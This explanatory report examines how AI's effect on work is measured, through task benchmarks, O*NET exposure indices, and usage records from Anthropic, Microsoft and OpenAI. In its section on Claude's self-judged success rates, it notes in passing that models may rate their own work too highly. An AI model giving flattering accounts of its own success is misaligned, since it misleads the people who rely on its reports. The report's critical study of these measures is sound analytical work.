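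GDPx scores also depend partly on whether a model is allowed to attempt a task. Some models have safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, and these sometimes stop them from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those domains and think either ranking could be called the correct one. A refusal is as useless to an employer as a failure, but it is little evidence of what the model could do.

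### Does a sudden rise contradict the rising tide?

An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months looks more like a crashing wave than the gradual tide that Mertens and colleagues describe. It is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, compared with the gain of about 0.45 that their equation for frontier models would give over the same period.

However, steady progress on the parts of a project can produce a sudden rise in completed projects. As an illustration, suppose that a project has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds independently with probability p. The probability of completing the project is then:

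P = pⁿ

| Success on each step | Project with 5 steps | Project with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 85% | 44% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

For the 20-step project, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 85% adds less than three percentage points to the completion rate, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds almost 24. A freelancer who counted only completed projects would therefore see little progress for a long time and then a lot.

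There is some evidence of progress that completion rates did not show. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two agents had come closer to finishing a project. Newer models generally came closer, even though almost all the projects failed. Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit for GDPx's law and finance tasks because pass-or-fail grading gave them too little information to compare models.

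Multiplying steps explains only part of the difference from the MIT results. In the illustration, a 20-step project goes from 2.5% to 41.3% when success on each step rises from 83.2% to 95.7%. That per-step rise is a gain of 1.5 in log-odds, which would take more than three and a half years at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured. Assuming 100 steps instead of 20 barely changes this. Something else must also have sped up progress on the RLI. The larger budgets and the critic agent probably helped, as did improvements in using software, which the MIT study did not test.

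In the Center for AI Safety's July results, success was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, although the simple formula also predicts that longer projects will fail more often if they have more steps. The type of work mattered more. Current agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they fit these projects poorly.

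This supports the MIT team's finding that AI success rates change little with task length. Lenient graders and a 700-word limit could have hidden a steeper decline in the MIT study, but RLI evaluators compared complete files with a professional's and rejected most of them. Mixing many types of work could still hide a steep decline within each type, and the Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in fields such as coding.

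The same mixing could hide waves. For example, if agents learned to operate 3D software well, many ring designs and building models could become feasible within a few months, even if agents still couldn't transcribe music. Designers would see a wave even if the average across all freelance work rose smoothly. Automation rates for each category over time would show whether this is happening, but the 240 projects are spread over 23 categories, an average of only about ten each.

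## Exposure estimates built on O*NET

GDPval is limited to 1,320 tasks and the Remote Labor Index to 240 projects because people had to do the work and then grade it. Exposure estimates can cover every task in O\*NET because raters only read task descriptions. The best-known estimates come from Eloundou and colleagues, who released them in 2023 and published a revised version in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose models they were assessing.

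### How raters labelled tasks

Raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could use up to 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. The raters judged whether the model would halve the time the worker needed to do a task at the same quality, meaning that the person who received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

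| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection finds defects |
| E1 | An LLM alone could halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2 | An LLM alone could not, but software built on it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |

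A fourth label, E3, covered tasks that needed a system for reading or creating images. The researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

E2 ratings depend heavily on the rater's imagination. According to the instructions, each side in a contract negotiation could write down its position and have an LLM resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to accept new tools. Eloundou and colleagues also call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it was easy for raters to understand, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

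The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly labelled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are general actions that several occupations can share, and the researchers then applied those labels to the tasks. This caused some errors because one activity can cover very different tasks. For example, O\*NET lists carrying out financial transactions as an activity both for casino cashiers who cash checks in person and for online merchants who email confirmations. An early version of GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks directly, with the occupation given for each one.

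### How often people and GPT-4 agreed

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether an LLM alone could halve the time (the E1 label). Each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so random labelling at those rates would produce about 75% agreement. The same figures imply that only about 5% of all tasks received E1 from both, so people and GPT-4 mostly chose different tasks even though they gave E1 to almost the same share.

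GPT-4 and people agreed much better about whether AI could halve the time a task takes, with or without added software. They agreed 82.1% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. GPT-4's own labels agreed about as often, 82.4% of the time, when the researchers slightly reworded its instructions.

### From task labels to an occupation's score

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with a choice about how much credit to give E2:

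score = (number of E1 tasks + w × number of E2 tasks) / number of tasks

Eloundou and colleagues calculated scores with w at 0, 0.5 and 1. Setting w at 0.5 gives E2 tasks half credit, to allow for the extra investment that new software would require. For survey researchers, the human ratings gave scores of 75.0% with w at 0 and 84.4% with w at 0.5. Those scores fit a list of 16 tasks, of which 12 are E1, three are E2 and one is E0.

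| Credit for E2 tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 16 | 75.0% |
| Half | (12 + 0.5 × 3) / 16 | 84.4% |
| Full | (12 + 3) / 16 | 93.8% |

If all 16 tasks took equally long, halving the time for the 12 E1 tasks would save 37.5% of a survey researcher's hours. A score of 84.4% therefore does not mean that AI could do that share of the job.

The headline shares depend just as much on the credit for E2. In the 2023 version, by human ratings, 3% of US workers were in occupations where an LLM alone exposed more than half of the tasks. Full credit for added software raised this to 49%. In the *Science* version, Eloundou and colleagues reported 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. The widely quoted 19% of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed comes from the half-credit score. These figures describe what people expected of AI in 2023, so they are now mainly of historical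 interest.

### The MIT filter as an exposure estimate

Mertens and colleagues chose tasks for the MIT study with a GPT-4 filter that was an exposure estimate for a text-only LLM, with a threshold of 10% time savings instead of 50%. GPT-4 also estimated the savings with added software and with models that handle images and sound, but the researchers did not use those ratings. Their filter is therefore closest to the E1 label, which GPT-4 gave to 14% of tasks in 2023, whereas 62.6% passed the MIT filter.

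The lower threshold lets in many tasks that involve only a little writing. Suppose a technician spends seven hours repairing a machine and one hour writing a report. If an LLM eliminated the writing, the technician would save 12.5% of the time, which is enough for the MIT filter but far below 50%. The MIT instructions also described a stronger model, which could handle about 100,000 words at once instead of 2,000.

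The MIT workers' scores partly test these estimates. On tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI could help, workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. But AI can speed a task up without finishing it. A draft that takes 20 minutes to correct may still save two hours, and on the MIT scale such answers score from 4 to 6. At most 10% of the answers scored below 4, so at least 90% were useful either as they were or after editing. The 90% figure is closer than the 60% to what GPT-4 was asked to estimate, although nobody measured whether editing an answer was quicker than starting from scratch.

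An acceptable answer does not prove that GPT-4 was right to judge a task suitable, because the answer might cover only the written part of the task. Workers also graded only tasks that had passed the filter, so their scores cannot show how many suitable tasks GPT-4 excluded.

Even so, the MIT study addresses a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged. Their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and the researchers thought good labels would require people who knew the work. The MIT study used such people and gave them something concrete to judge.

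### The Iceberg Index

A different team, led from MIT and including researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, measured exposure through skills and wages in *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025). They matched more than 13,000 AI tools to over 32,000 skills that workers use, and counted a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to perform relevant tasks. They then weighted each skill by its importance and prevalence in an occupation and expressed the total as a share of wages.

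The result was 11.7% of the US wage bill, or about $1.2 trillion, mostly in administrative, financial and professional work. The name comes from a comparison with computing and technology, where AI adoption is already visible and which the team puts at 2.2% of wages. The 2.2% figure describes adoption, while the 11.7% figure describes what AI could technically do.

The 11.7% doesn't measure how well AI performs, because nobody graded any work. A skill counts if AI has demonstrated it in at least one context, so a contract-review tool could count even if it often missed important clauses. Chopra and colleagues draw the same contrast when they say that GDPval tests what models can do on isolated tasks, whereas their index covers the tools available across the workforce. They also say the index does not predict job losses or the pace of adoption.

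The estimate is less well tested than the project's scale may suggest. The team simulated 151 million workers but left the simulation's results on adoption to future work. In one validation test, the researchers checked whether people move between occupations with similar skills, and their method identified 85% of the common moves. This is good evidence that the skill profiles describe real occupations, but it doesn't show that AI can perform the skills.

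### The International Labour Organization's index

O\*NET describes American jobs, and people with the same job title may do different work elsewhere. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency, lists this among the limits of most exposure estimates. The ILO's own index, published in *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), uses Polish data on tasks. According to Aix-Marseille University, the researchers compared these data with a survey and held several rounds of discussion with international experts. They used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for tasks in the international classification of occupations.

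*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. It reports that about 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest category.

According to the ILO brief, workers understand their own tasks but may misjudge technology because they fear it or do not know it well. Workers in the MIT study judged finished answers instead of AI's potential, which largely avoided this problem.

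### Do the indices agree?

Exposure indices built in quite different ways often rank occupations similarly. Edward Felten and colleagues built one of the most widely used, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), without an LLM. They combined experts' ratings of progress in areas such as image recognition with crowd workers' judgements about which human abilities each area relates to. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared AIOE with LLM-based scores. Two other papers made comparisons with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used a British index, and *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used an index of how far AI could assist workers.

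| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scores and AIOE | 0.83 | *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* |
| British index and Eloundou's human ratings | 0.76 (ranks) | *Nine Raters, One Index* |
| British index and Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings | 0.75 (ranks) | *Nine Raters, One Index* |
| Assistance index and Eloundou's full-credit score | 0.85 | *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* |
| Assistance index and Eloundou's LLM-only score | 0.21 | *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* |

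Much of this agreement probably comes from the indices separating desk work from manual work. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* analyzed 11 indices and found that a single dimension explained 62% of the variation. It interprets this dimension as AI's general relevance to cognitive work. Two indices can therefore both rank accountants as more exposed than roofers but rank accountants and lawyers differently.

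Older indices sometimes place the most risk in low-paid work. In the ILO's comparison, Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation risk have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, compared with 0.54 for AIOE and 0.42 for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The result for a particular job can also depend on how exposure is defined. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) estimated which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. Firefighters scored very low on this index but slightly above the median on Eloundou's LLM-only score.

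Two indexes can also be highly correlated but give very different headline estimates of exposure. If one gave every occupation exactly half the score that the other did, their correlation would still be 1.

### Rerunning the scoring with newer models

Different models give very different exposure estimates. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models apply the standard instructions to identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. In an IZA World of Labor article, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the researchers adds that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

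These differences also affect research on employment. When Yin and colleagues used the competing scores to estimate AI's effects on workers, the size of the effect varied by a factor of 2.4. At county level, the estimate changed from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model produced the scores.

Mouchel and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in November 2026 with seven open-weight models. They updated the instructions to describe a current AI agent that can browse the web and use office software, and they weighted tasks by how much of a worker's time each takes. The main results below come from a version adjusted to fit records of Claude use. That version's occupation scores correlated at 0.853 with the 2023 GPT-4 scores, and the rank correlation was 0.911.

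The number of exposed workers still depended mostly on how much credit they gave for software that nobody has built yet:

| Credit for tasks that need added software or image capabilities | Workers in exposed occupations, 2023 labels | Workers in exposed occupations, 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

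An occupation counts as exposed here if its score is above 50%. The newer models gave less weight to possible future software, so the 2026 count is lower when that software gets half or full credit. They more often rated AI as already able to help by itself, so the count is higher when future software gets no credit. Whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much credit future software gets, and Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle that choice. With no credit, the correlation between the two rankings also fell to 0.54.

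Some occupations' scores changed a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. The original GPT-4 scores for court reporters are consistent with a list of 14 tasks, 13 of them labelled E1, which looks generous for a job that consists largely of taking down speech as people talk. Under the 2026 instructions, models had to find the step that takes up most of the time and base the label on it.

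The prompt also affected the estimates a great deal. Before any adjustment for Claude use, 69.0 million workers were in exposed occupations when the seven models received fairly simple instructions. The count fell to 39.0 million when the prompt also included news and research about AI, facts about working conditions, and directions to break each task into steps. By contrast, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) concludes that exposure scores are robust to prompting, because its completely different prompts produced scores that correlated highly with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Both findings can be true, since a prompt can shift nearly every score without changing the order of occupations much.

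### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that AI should not rate AI. The ILO brief warns that models may overestimate their own abilities and that their judgements reflect patterns in text instead of what happens in workplaces. TechEquity also objects to human raters who lack expertise in the job.

Defenders of LLM ratings can point to the British index, which was rated by LLMs but correlates almost equally with GPT-4's ratings and human ones. If LLMs merely shared a bias, it should match GPT-4's ratings better. Mouchel and colleagues also checked their labels against a separate classification of physical and non-physical tasks, which GPT-5 made and people validated. Given one task of each kind, their versions of the exposure index ranked the non-physical task as more exposed 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the 2023 labels. These results support the way LLMs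 rank tasks and occupations, but they don't help much with the level of exposure, on which models disagree by a factor of 3.6. People reading the same short descriptions could also make the same mistakes as an LLM.

A simple count also treats trivial and central tasks alike. Preparing checks is one of a waiter's 27 tasks, so it would make up 3.7% of the score however little time it took. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in some of their analyses. For survey researchers, this weighting could put the half-credit score anywhere from 75% to 91%, depending on which of the 16 tasks were core. Eloundou and colleagues also tried O\*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their overall results, but they admit that ignoring importance gives barbers a curiously high score. Mouchel and colleagues' time weights are a better solution, since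 a claim about time saved depends on how long each task takes.

The labels also go out of date. The 2023 instructions listed searching the internet and summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words among the things added software might do, but ordinary chatbots now do both. If the three E2 tasks in the survey researcher example became E1, the LLM-only score would rise from 75% to 93.8% even though the job had not changed. The AI company Cohere (2026) argues that the limits of these fixed scores compound when people reuse them in policy analysis. Forecasts built on the scores include the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*.

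Eloundou and colleagues warned that their labels would change as AI developed. The full-credit score is less sensitive to these changes, because it already counts tasks that move from E2 to E1 in full. The other scores can be updated by repeating the ratings, which takes much less work than testing AI on thousands of tasks. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to be rerun on a schedule and to keep earlier versions, so that researchers can see which labels changed. Comparing versions will be informative only if the instructions stay the same, because a new definition of AI can change a label even without new evidence.

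## Records of which tasks people bring to AI

Exposure ratings rely on someone imagining how a worker might use AI. AI companies can instead count what their users ask for. Anthropic does this in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index, which had three editions in 2026. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) came out in January and uses data from November 2025. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) came out in March and uses data from February. The latest came out in June, when Anthropic also last updated the index's website.

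### How a conversation becomes an O\*NET task

For the January edition, Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat app. It took another million records from its programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software. All of them came from one week. Claude read the anonymized transcripts and matched them to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic's researchers saw only totals, and the system hid any group with fewer than 15 conversations and five user accounts. A task's share is the fraction of conversations in the sample that were labeled with it.

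Keeping people from reading the transcripts protects privacy but makes the labels hard to check. When Anthropic added new measures in January, such as whether Claude had succeeded, it compared Claude's answers with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts. These came from users who had sent feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. Anthropic says neither set fully represents real use and calls the measures "directionally accurate", meaning they should be more reliable for comparisons than for exact levels.

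Many conversations that have nothing to do with anyone's job still receive an O\*NET label, which is one source of error. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% personal. Anthropic found that the average wage attached to Claude.ai tasks fell slightly by February, partly because people more often asked simple questions about things like sports results and the weather. Those questions had been matched to paid occupations.

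A label also describes the task requested, not the user's occupation. If a sales manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet macro, the conversation will probably count toward programming. In the survey for the June edition, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other parts of their work. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) likewise describes workers using AI for tasks outside their occupation.

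Anthropic also sometimes changes the model that assigns the labels. It used Claude Sonnet 4 for the August 2025 data and Sonnet 4.5 for the November data. Anthropic says such changes usually have modest effects, but many of the shifts between editions are only a few percentage points.

### The ten commonest tasks

People use Claude for more than 3,000 O\*NET tasks, but a few of these tasks account for much of the use. If use were spread evenly over 3,000 tasks, any ten would account for a third of one percent.

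| Sample | Share of the ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Share of the ten commonest tasks, API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The most common task in November was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records. Computer and mathematical tasks together made up about a third of Claude.ai use and nearly half of API use.

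Anthropic attributes the fall from 24% to 19% partly to programmers moving from the chat app to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and whose traffic goes through the API. It also points to coursework, which fell to 12% of conversations partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and to an influx of casual users, which raised personal use to 42%. Work made up the remaining 46% or so, the same as in November. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that people had found many new uses for Claude at work, since almost all of the tasks in the February sample had also appeared in earlier ones.

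Claude Code splits a piece of programming into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. One bug fix may therefore appear under several O\*NET tasks, which makes coding look more varied than it is. Without this splitting, the concentration of API use would probably have risen by more than one point.

### Delegating and collaborating

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion ("directive" use) or only passes back feedback so that Claude can finish. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check the user's own work.

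In January 2025, 56% of Claude.ai conversations were augmentation and 41% were automation. Automation led 49% to 47% in August, and augmentation led again in November, 52% to 45%. Directive use rose from 27% to 39% and then fell to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory encouraged people to collaborate, though the change of labelling model between August and November could also have contributed. In the API, about three quarters of the November records were automation, but that share had fallen sharply by February.

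More delegation does not necessarily mean that Claude makes more decisions. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole task but leaves it little to decide. Collaboration is also ambiguous evidence of Claude's ability. A user who goes back and forth with Claude eight times may be developing an idea or trying to get it to correct the same mistake.

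How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions more often use Anthropic's strongest models, but Claude had more autonomy in them even when the model was the same. Delegation can therefore increase because people switch products, even if the models' abilities stay the same.

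### Asking the users

The June edition adds a survey that asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Anthropic linked the survey to about 9,700 respondents' use of Claude in May and early June. The answers were usually higher than Anthropic's figure for the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, but they were lower than estimates of what a language model could do in theory.

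Usage records may therefore underestimate what AI can do, but the respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. People who use Claude heavily have probably found more uses for it than their colleagues have. Respondents also answered for their own jobs, which may not include every task O\*NET lists.

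Respondents with at least 15 years of experience gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do than respondents in their first year, by about ten percentage points. The more experienced group may have harder tasks, or they may notice more of AI's mistakes. If they do notice more, some graders in the MIT study may have missed mistakes, because the study accepted people with as little as six months in the occupation.

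Close to six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks in a year. The expected increase was about the same in occupations where people already use AI a lot as in those where they use it little. Anthropic calls this consistent with what the MIT team terms a "rising tide". These are only expectations, though, and people with no particular knowledge of their field's prospects might all guess a similar increase.

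### How Claude judges its own success

The January edition introduced a measure of success, in which Claude judged whether it had completed the task in each sampled transcript. Anthropic tried simple and detailed versions of the question and kept a simple one because it matched human ratings better. Claude separately estimated how long a person would need without AI and how long the user had spent with it. It reasoned step by step before estimating times, which made the estimates considerably more accurate, but judged success without doing so.

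| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Success also varied with the kind of request. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life and 61% of those about developing software.

The 67% is hard to compare with the MIT study's 60% because the judges had different information. MIT's workers compared each answer with what a manager in the occupation would accept. Claude had only the transcript, which usually ends before anyone uses the result. If a user copies a contract clause into a document and a colleague later finds a mistake in it, the conversation still looks like a success. A user who leaves without replying could be satisfied or fed up. Claude was also judging work by Claude, and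 models may rate their own answers too highly.

The API's lower rate partly reflects how Anthropic collects the data. Each API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, with no link to the rest of that session. A response that correctly completes the third of ten steps may therefore look unfinished. For app records, Claude could read the whole conversation, including any corrections the user made.

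Anthropic used this measure to revise its estimate that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. When it multiplied each task's time saving by the task's success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using the app's data and 1.0 using the API's. Any errors in Claude's judgements of success and time carry over to these figures. The gain also depends on how easily workers can do more of the tasks AI speeds up. It is smaller if their other tasks limit them, as classroom hours limit a teacher who plans lessons faster.

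### Success on longer tasks

In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data reached 50% at 3.5 hours. Anthropic compares this with METR's time horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. In the app, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the line would not reach 50% until about 19 hours, well beyond the length of task in a typical conversation.

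These results give rough duration slopes, which show how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The API row below uses half an hour and five hours as typical task lengths for Anthropic's two groups. The app row assumes that half-hour tasks succeed 70% of the time and that success then falls in a straight line to 50% at 19 hours.

| | Half-hour task | Five-hour task | Duration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
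| Claude through the API | 60% | 45% | About −0.6 |
| Claude.ai | 70% (assumed) | 65% | About −0.2 |
| MIT study, all 41 models | 65% | 59% | −0.27 |

The app's slope is close to the MIT study's, while the API's is more than twice as steep, though still well short of the −1.08 for METR's data. The format would suggest the opposite, since MIT's models gave one answer to one prompt, as in the API records. One possible reason is that programming, which makes up much of the API's use, leaves less room for mistakes, which is how Mertens and colleagues explain METR's steep slope. Another is that Claude may be stricter than the MIT graders about long answers that leave something out.

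The comparison is also loose because Anthropic plotted averages for O\*NET tasks, not individual requests. "Debugging" can mean correcting one line or reworking a large program, and an average hides any difference in their success rates. The chart also counts each task once, however often people request it. Based on the line, a task of average length in the API should succeed more than half the time, but only 49% of all API requests did, so the most requested tasks probably fail more often than the rest.

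Claude also estimated both quantities in the chart. If it guesses that a task was long because the transcript is confused and unfinished, long tasks will appear to fail more often than they do. Its time estimates correlate with the actual time people spent on software engineering tasks, but Anthropic has less evidence for other kinds of work.

### Which tasks reach the records

Claude's users choose which tasks to bring it, whereas METR and MIT chose the tasks that models attempted in their tests. Users have little reason to bring Claude work they expect it to get wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the success rate higher than it would be on all the tasks people have.

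The effect could be large. Suppose Claude could do 80% of a lawyer's short tasks and 40% of her long ones. She guesses correctly four times out of five whether it will succeed, and brings only the tasks she expects it to complete. Claude would then succeed on 94% of the short tasks she brings and 73% of the long ones. Using the 73% as a measure of Claude's ability on long tasks would overestimate that ability by 33 percentage points.

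The duration slope would not change in this example, because her guesses multiply the odds of success by four for both kinds of task. It would become flatter if she chose long tasks more carefully than short ones. She probably would, because a long task takes more effort to explain and wastes more time if it fails.

People also break up long tasks. Someone with a ten-hour report to write may ask for an outline on Monday and a section each day after that. If these requests are in separate conversations, the records show several short successes and no ten-hour task. If they are in one conversation, the records may show a ten-hour task that Claude completed only because the user corrected it at every stage. Anthropic suggests that this kind of feedback explains why success in the app falls so slowly as tasks get longer.

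Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about three points when both groups were doing the same narrowly defined task, and about four after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests. But people who got poor results may also have quit within six months, which would raise the success rate among those who stayed even if nobody had learned anything.

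For the same reasons, a better model would not necessarily raise the success rate. People may respond by asking for harder things. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that this happened with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. In the first half of 2026, there was a nearly tenfold increase in the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If those requests failed more often than the easy ones they replaced, Codex's success rate could have fallen while Codex improved.

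### Microsoft's and OpenAI's records

In *Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. They had a language model label each conversation once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to teach someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels had nothing in common.

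This distinction would help with Anthropic's data, where education tasks are the second largest group on Claude.ai. Most of those conversations are students getting help with coursework, so Claude is doing something like a teacher's work, but few teachers are delegating that work to it.

Tomlinson and colleagues used O\*NET's broader work activities instead of its tasks. They gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on how often its activities came up, how often the AI seemed to complete them, and how much of each activity it could help with. Users most often wanted help with gathering information and with writing. As in Anthropic's index, the researchers used a model to judge whether the AI had succeeded, but they also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from some users.

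OpenAI's main study of its own chatbot is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which also used automated labels so that nobody read users' messages. It covered personal accounts and found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. Writing was the largest category of work-related messages, at about 40%. In most writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

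The companies' users differ most in how much they use AI for programming. It accounted for about 4% of ChatGPT messages in that study. Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact* reports a slightly different breakdown from OpenAI, in which programming, data science and mathematics together made up 7% of use, behind learning at 20% and writing at 18%. On Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third. Neither company's figures measure how much programming people do with AI in general, and relying on Claude's alone would lead to an overestimate. Copilot's data alone would suggest that people mainly use AI to look things up.

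Writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT in companies, according to OpenAI, but almost half of the messages from software and data departments are about code, and 60% of those from IT and security are how-to questions. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users in business legal departments grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Engineers had started much earlier, so the faster growth does not mean that lawyers now use Codex more than engineers do.

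Measures of AI use also depend on what a company counts. In June, Codex produced 64% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) that OpenAI's enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. An agent like Codex can write thousands of tokens for one request, so its share of requests was presumably much smaller. Anthropic counts conversations in its app, so a question about the weather counts as much as a day spent on a financial model.

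### Does better performance bring more use?

If how much people used AI depended mainly on how good it was, use in a field should grow after benchmark scores in that field improve. An OpenAI study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar tested a version of this idea. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), reports that business users send three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives more exact figures for April 20 to November 22, when weekly requests to frontier models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold.

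Most of the growth in frontier requests therefore came from people switching models. The total number of requests rose only 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share must have grown about two and a half times to account for the rest of the increase.

For 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, Mokski and Sarkar looked at how much GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, had improved on GDPval's tasks. They compared this with how fast frontier models' share of each department's use had grown, and found a correlation of 0.34. This means that departments with bigger benchmark gains tended to move more of their requests to the stronger models. It doesn't mean that they sent more requests overall or gave AI new kinds of work.

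A correlation of 0.34 is also weak evidence with only 19 departments. It would account for about 12% of the variation between them. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Newsroom America quotes the study as concluding that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but leave out other influences. The claim about other influences is better supported than the claim about forecasting.

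Anthropic has evidence that people consider a model's ability when they choose one. Its strongest models at the time, the Opus class, cost more per token than its others and used up a subscriber's allowance faster. Paying users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the app and 2.8 points in the API, where customers pay for each token. People seem to pay for a better model when the work is valuable enough, so cost is part of the decision even for those who already use AI.

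### The cost of handing work over

Companies also have to pay to set AI up and check its work. Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026) argue in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand a task to AI when AI does it more cheaply than a person, which may be long after AI becomes able to do it.

Their evidence comes from earlier MIT FutureTech research on computer vision, which lets software inspect images. The researchers examined whether firms would save money by automating about 1,000 visual tasks, after paying to build, run and maintain the systems. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all of them. A large bread factory could afford a system that checks ingredients for spoilage because it would spread the cost over millions of loaves, but a corner bakery would pay about as much to save only a small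 part of one worker's day.

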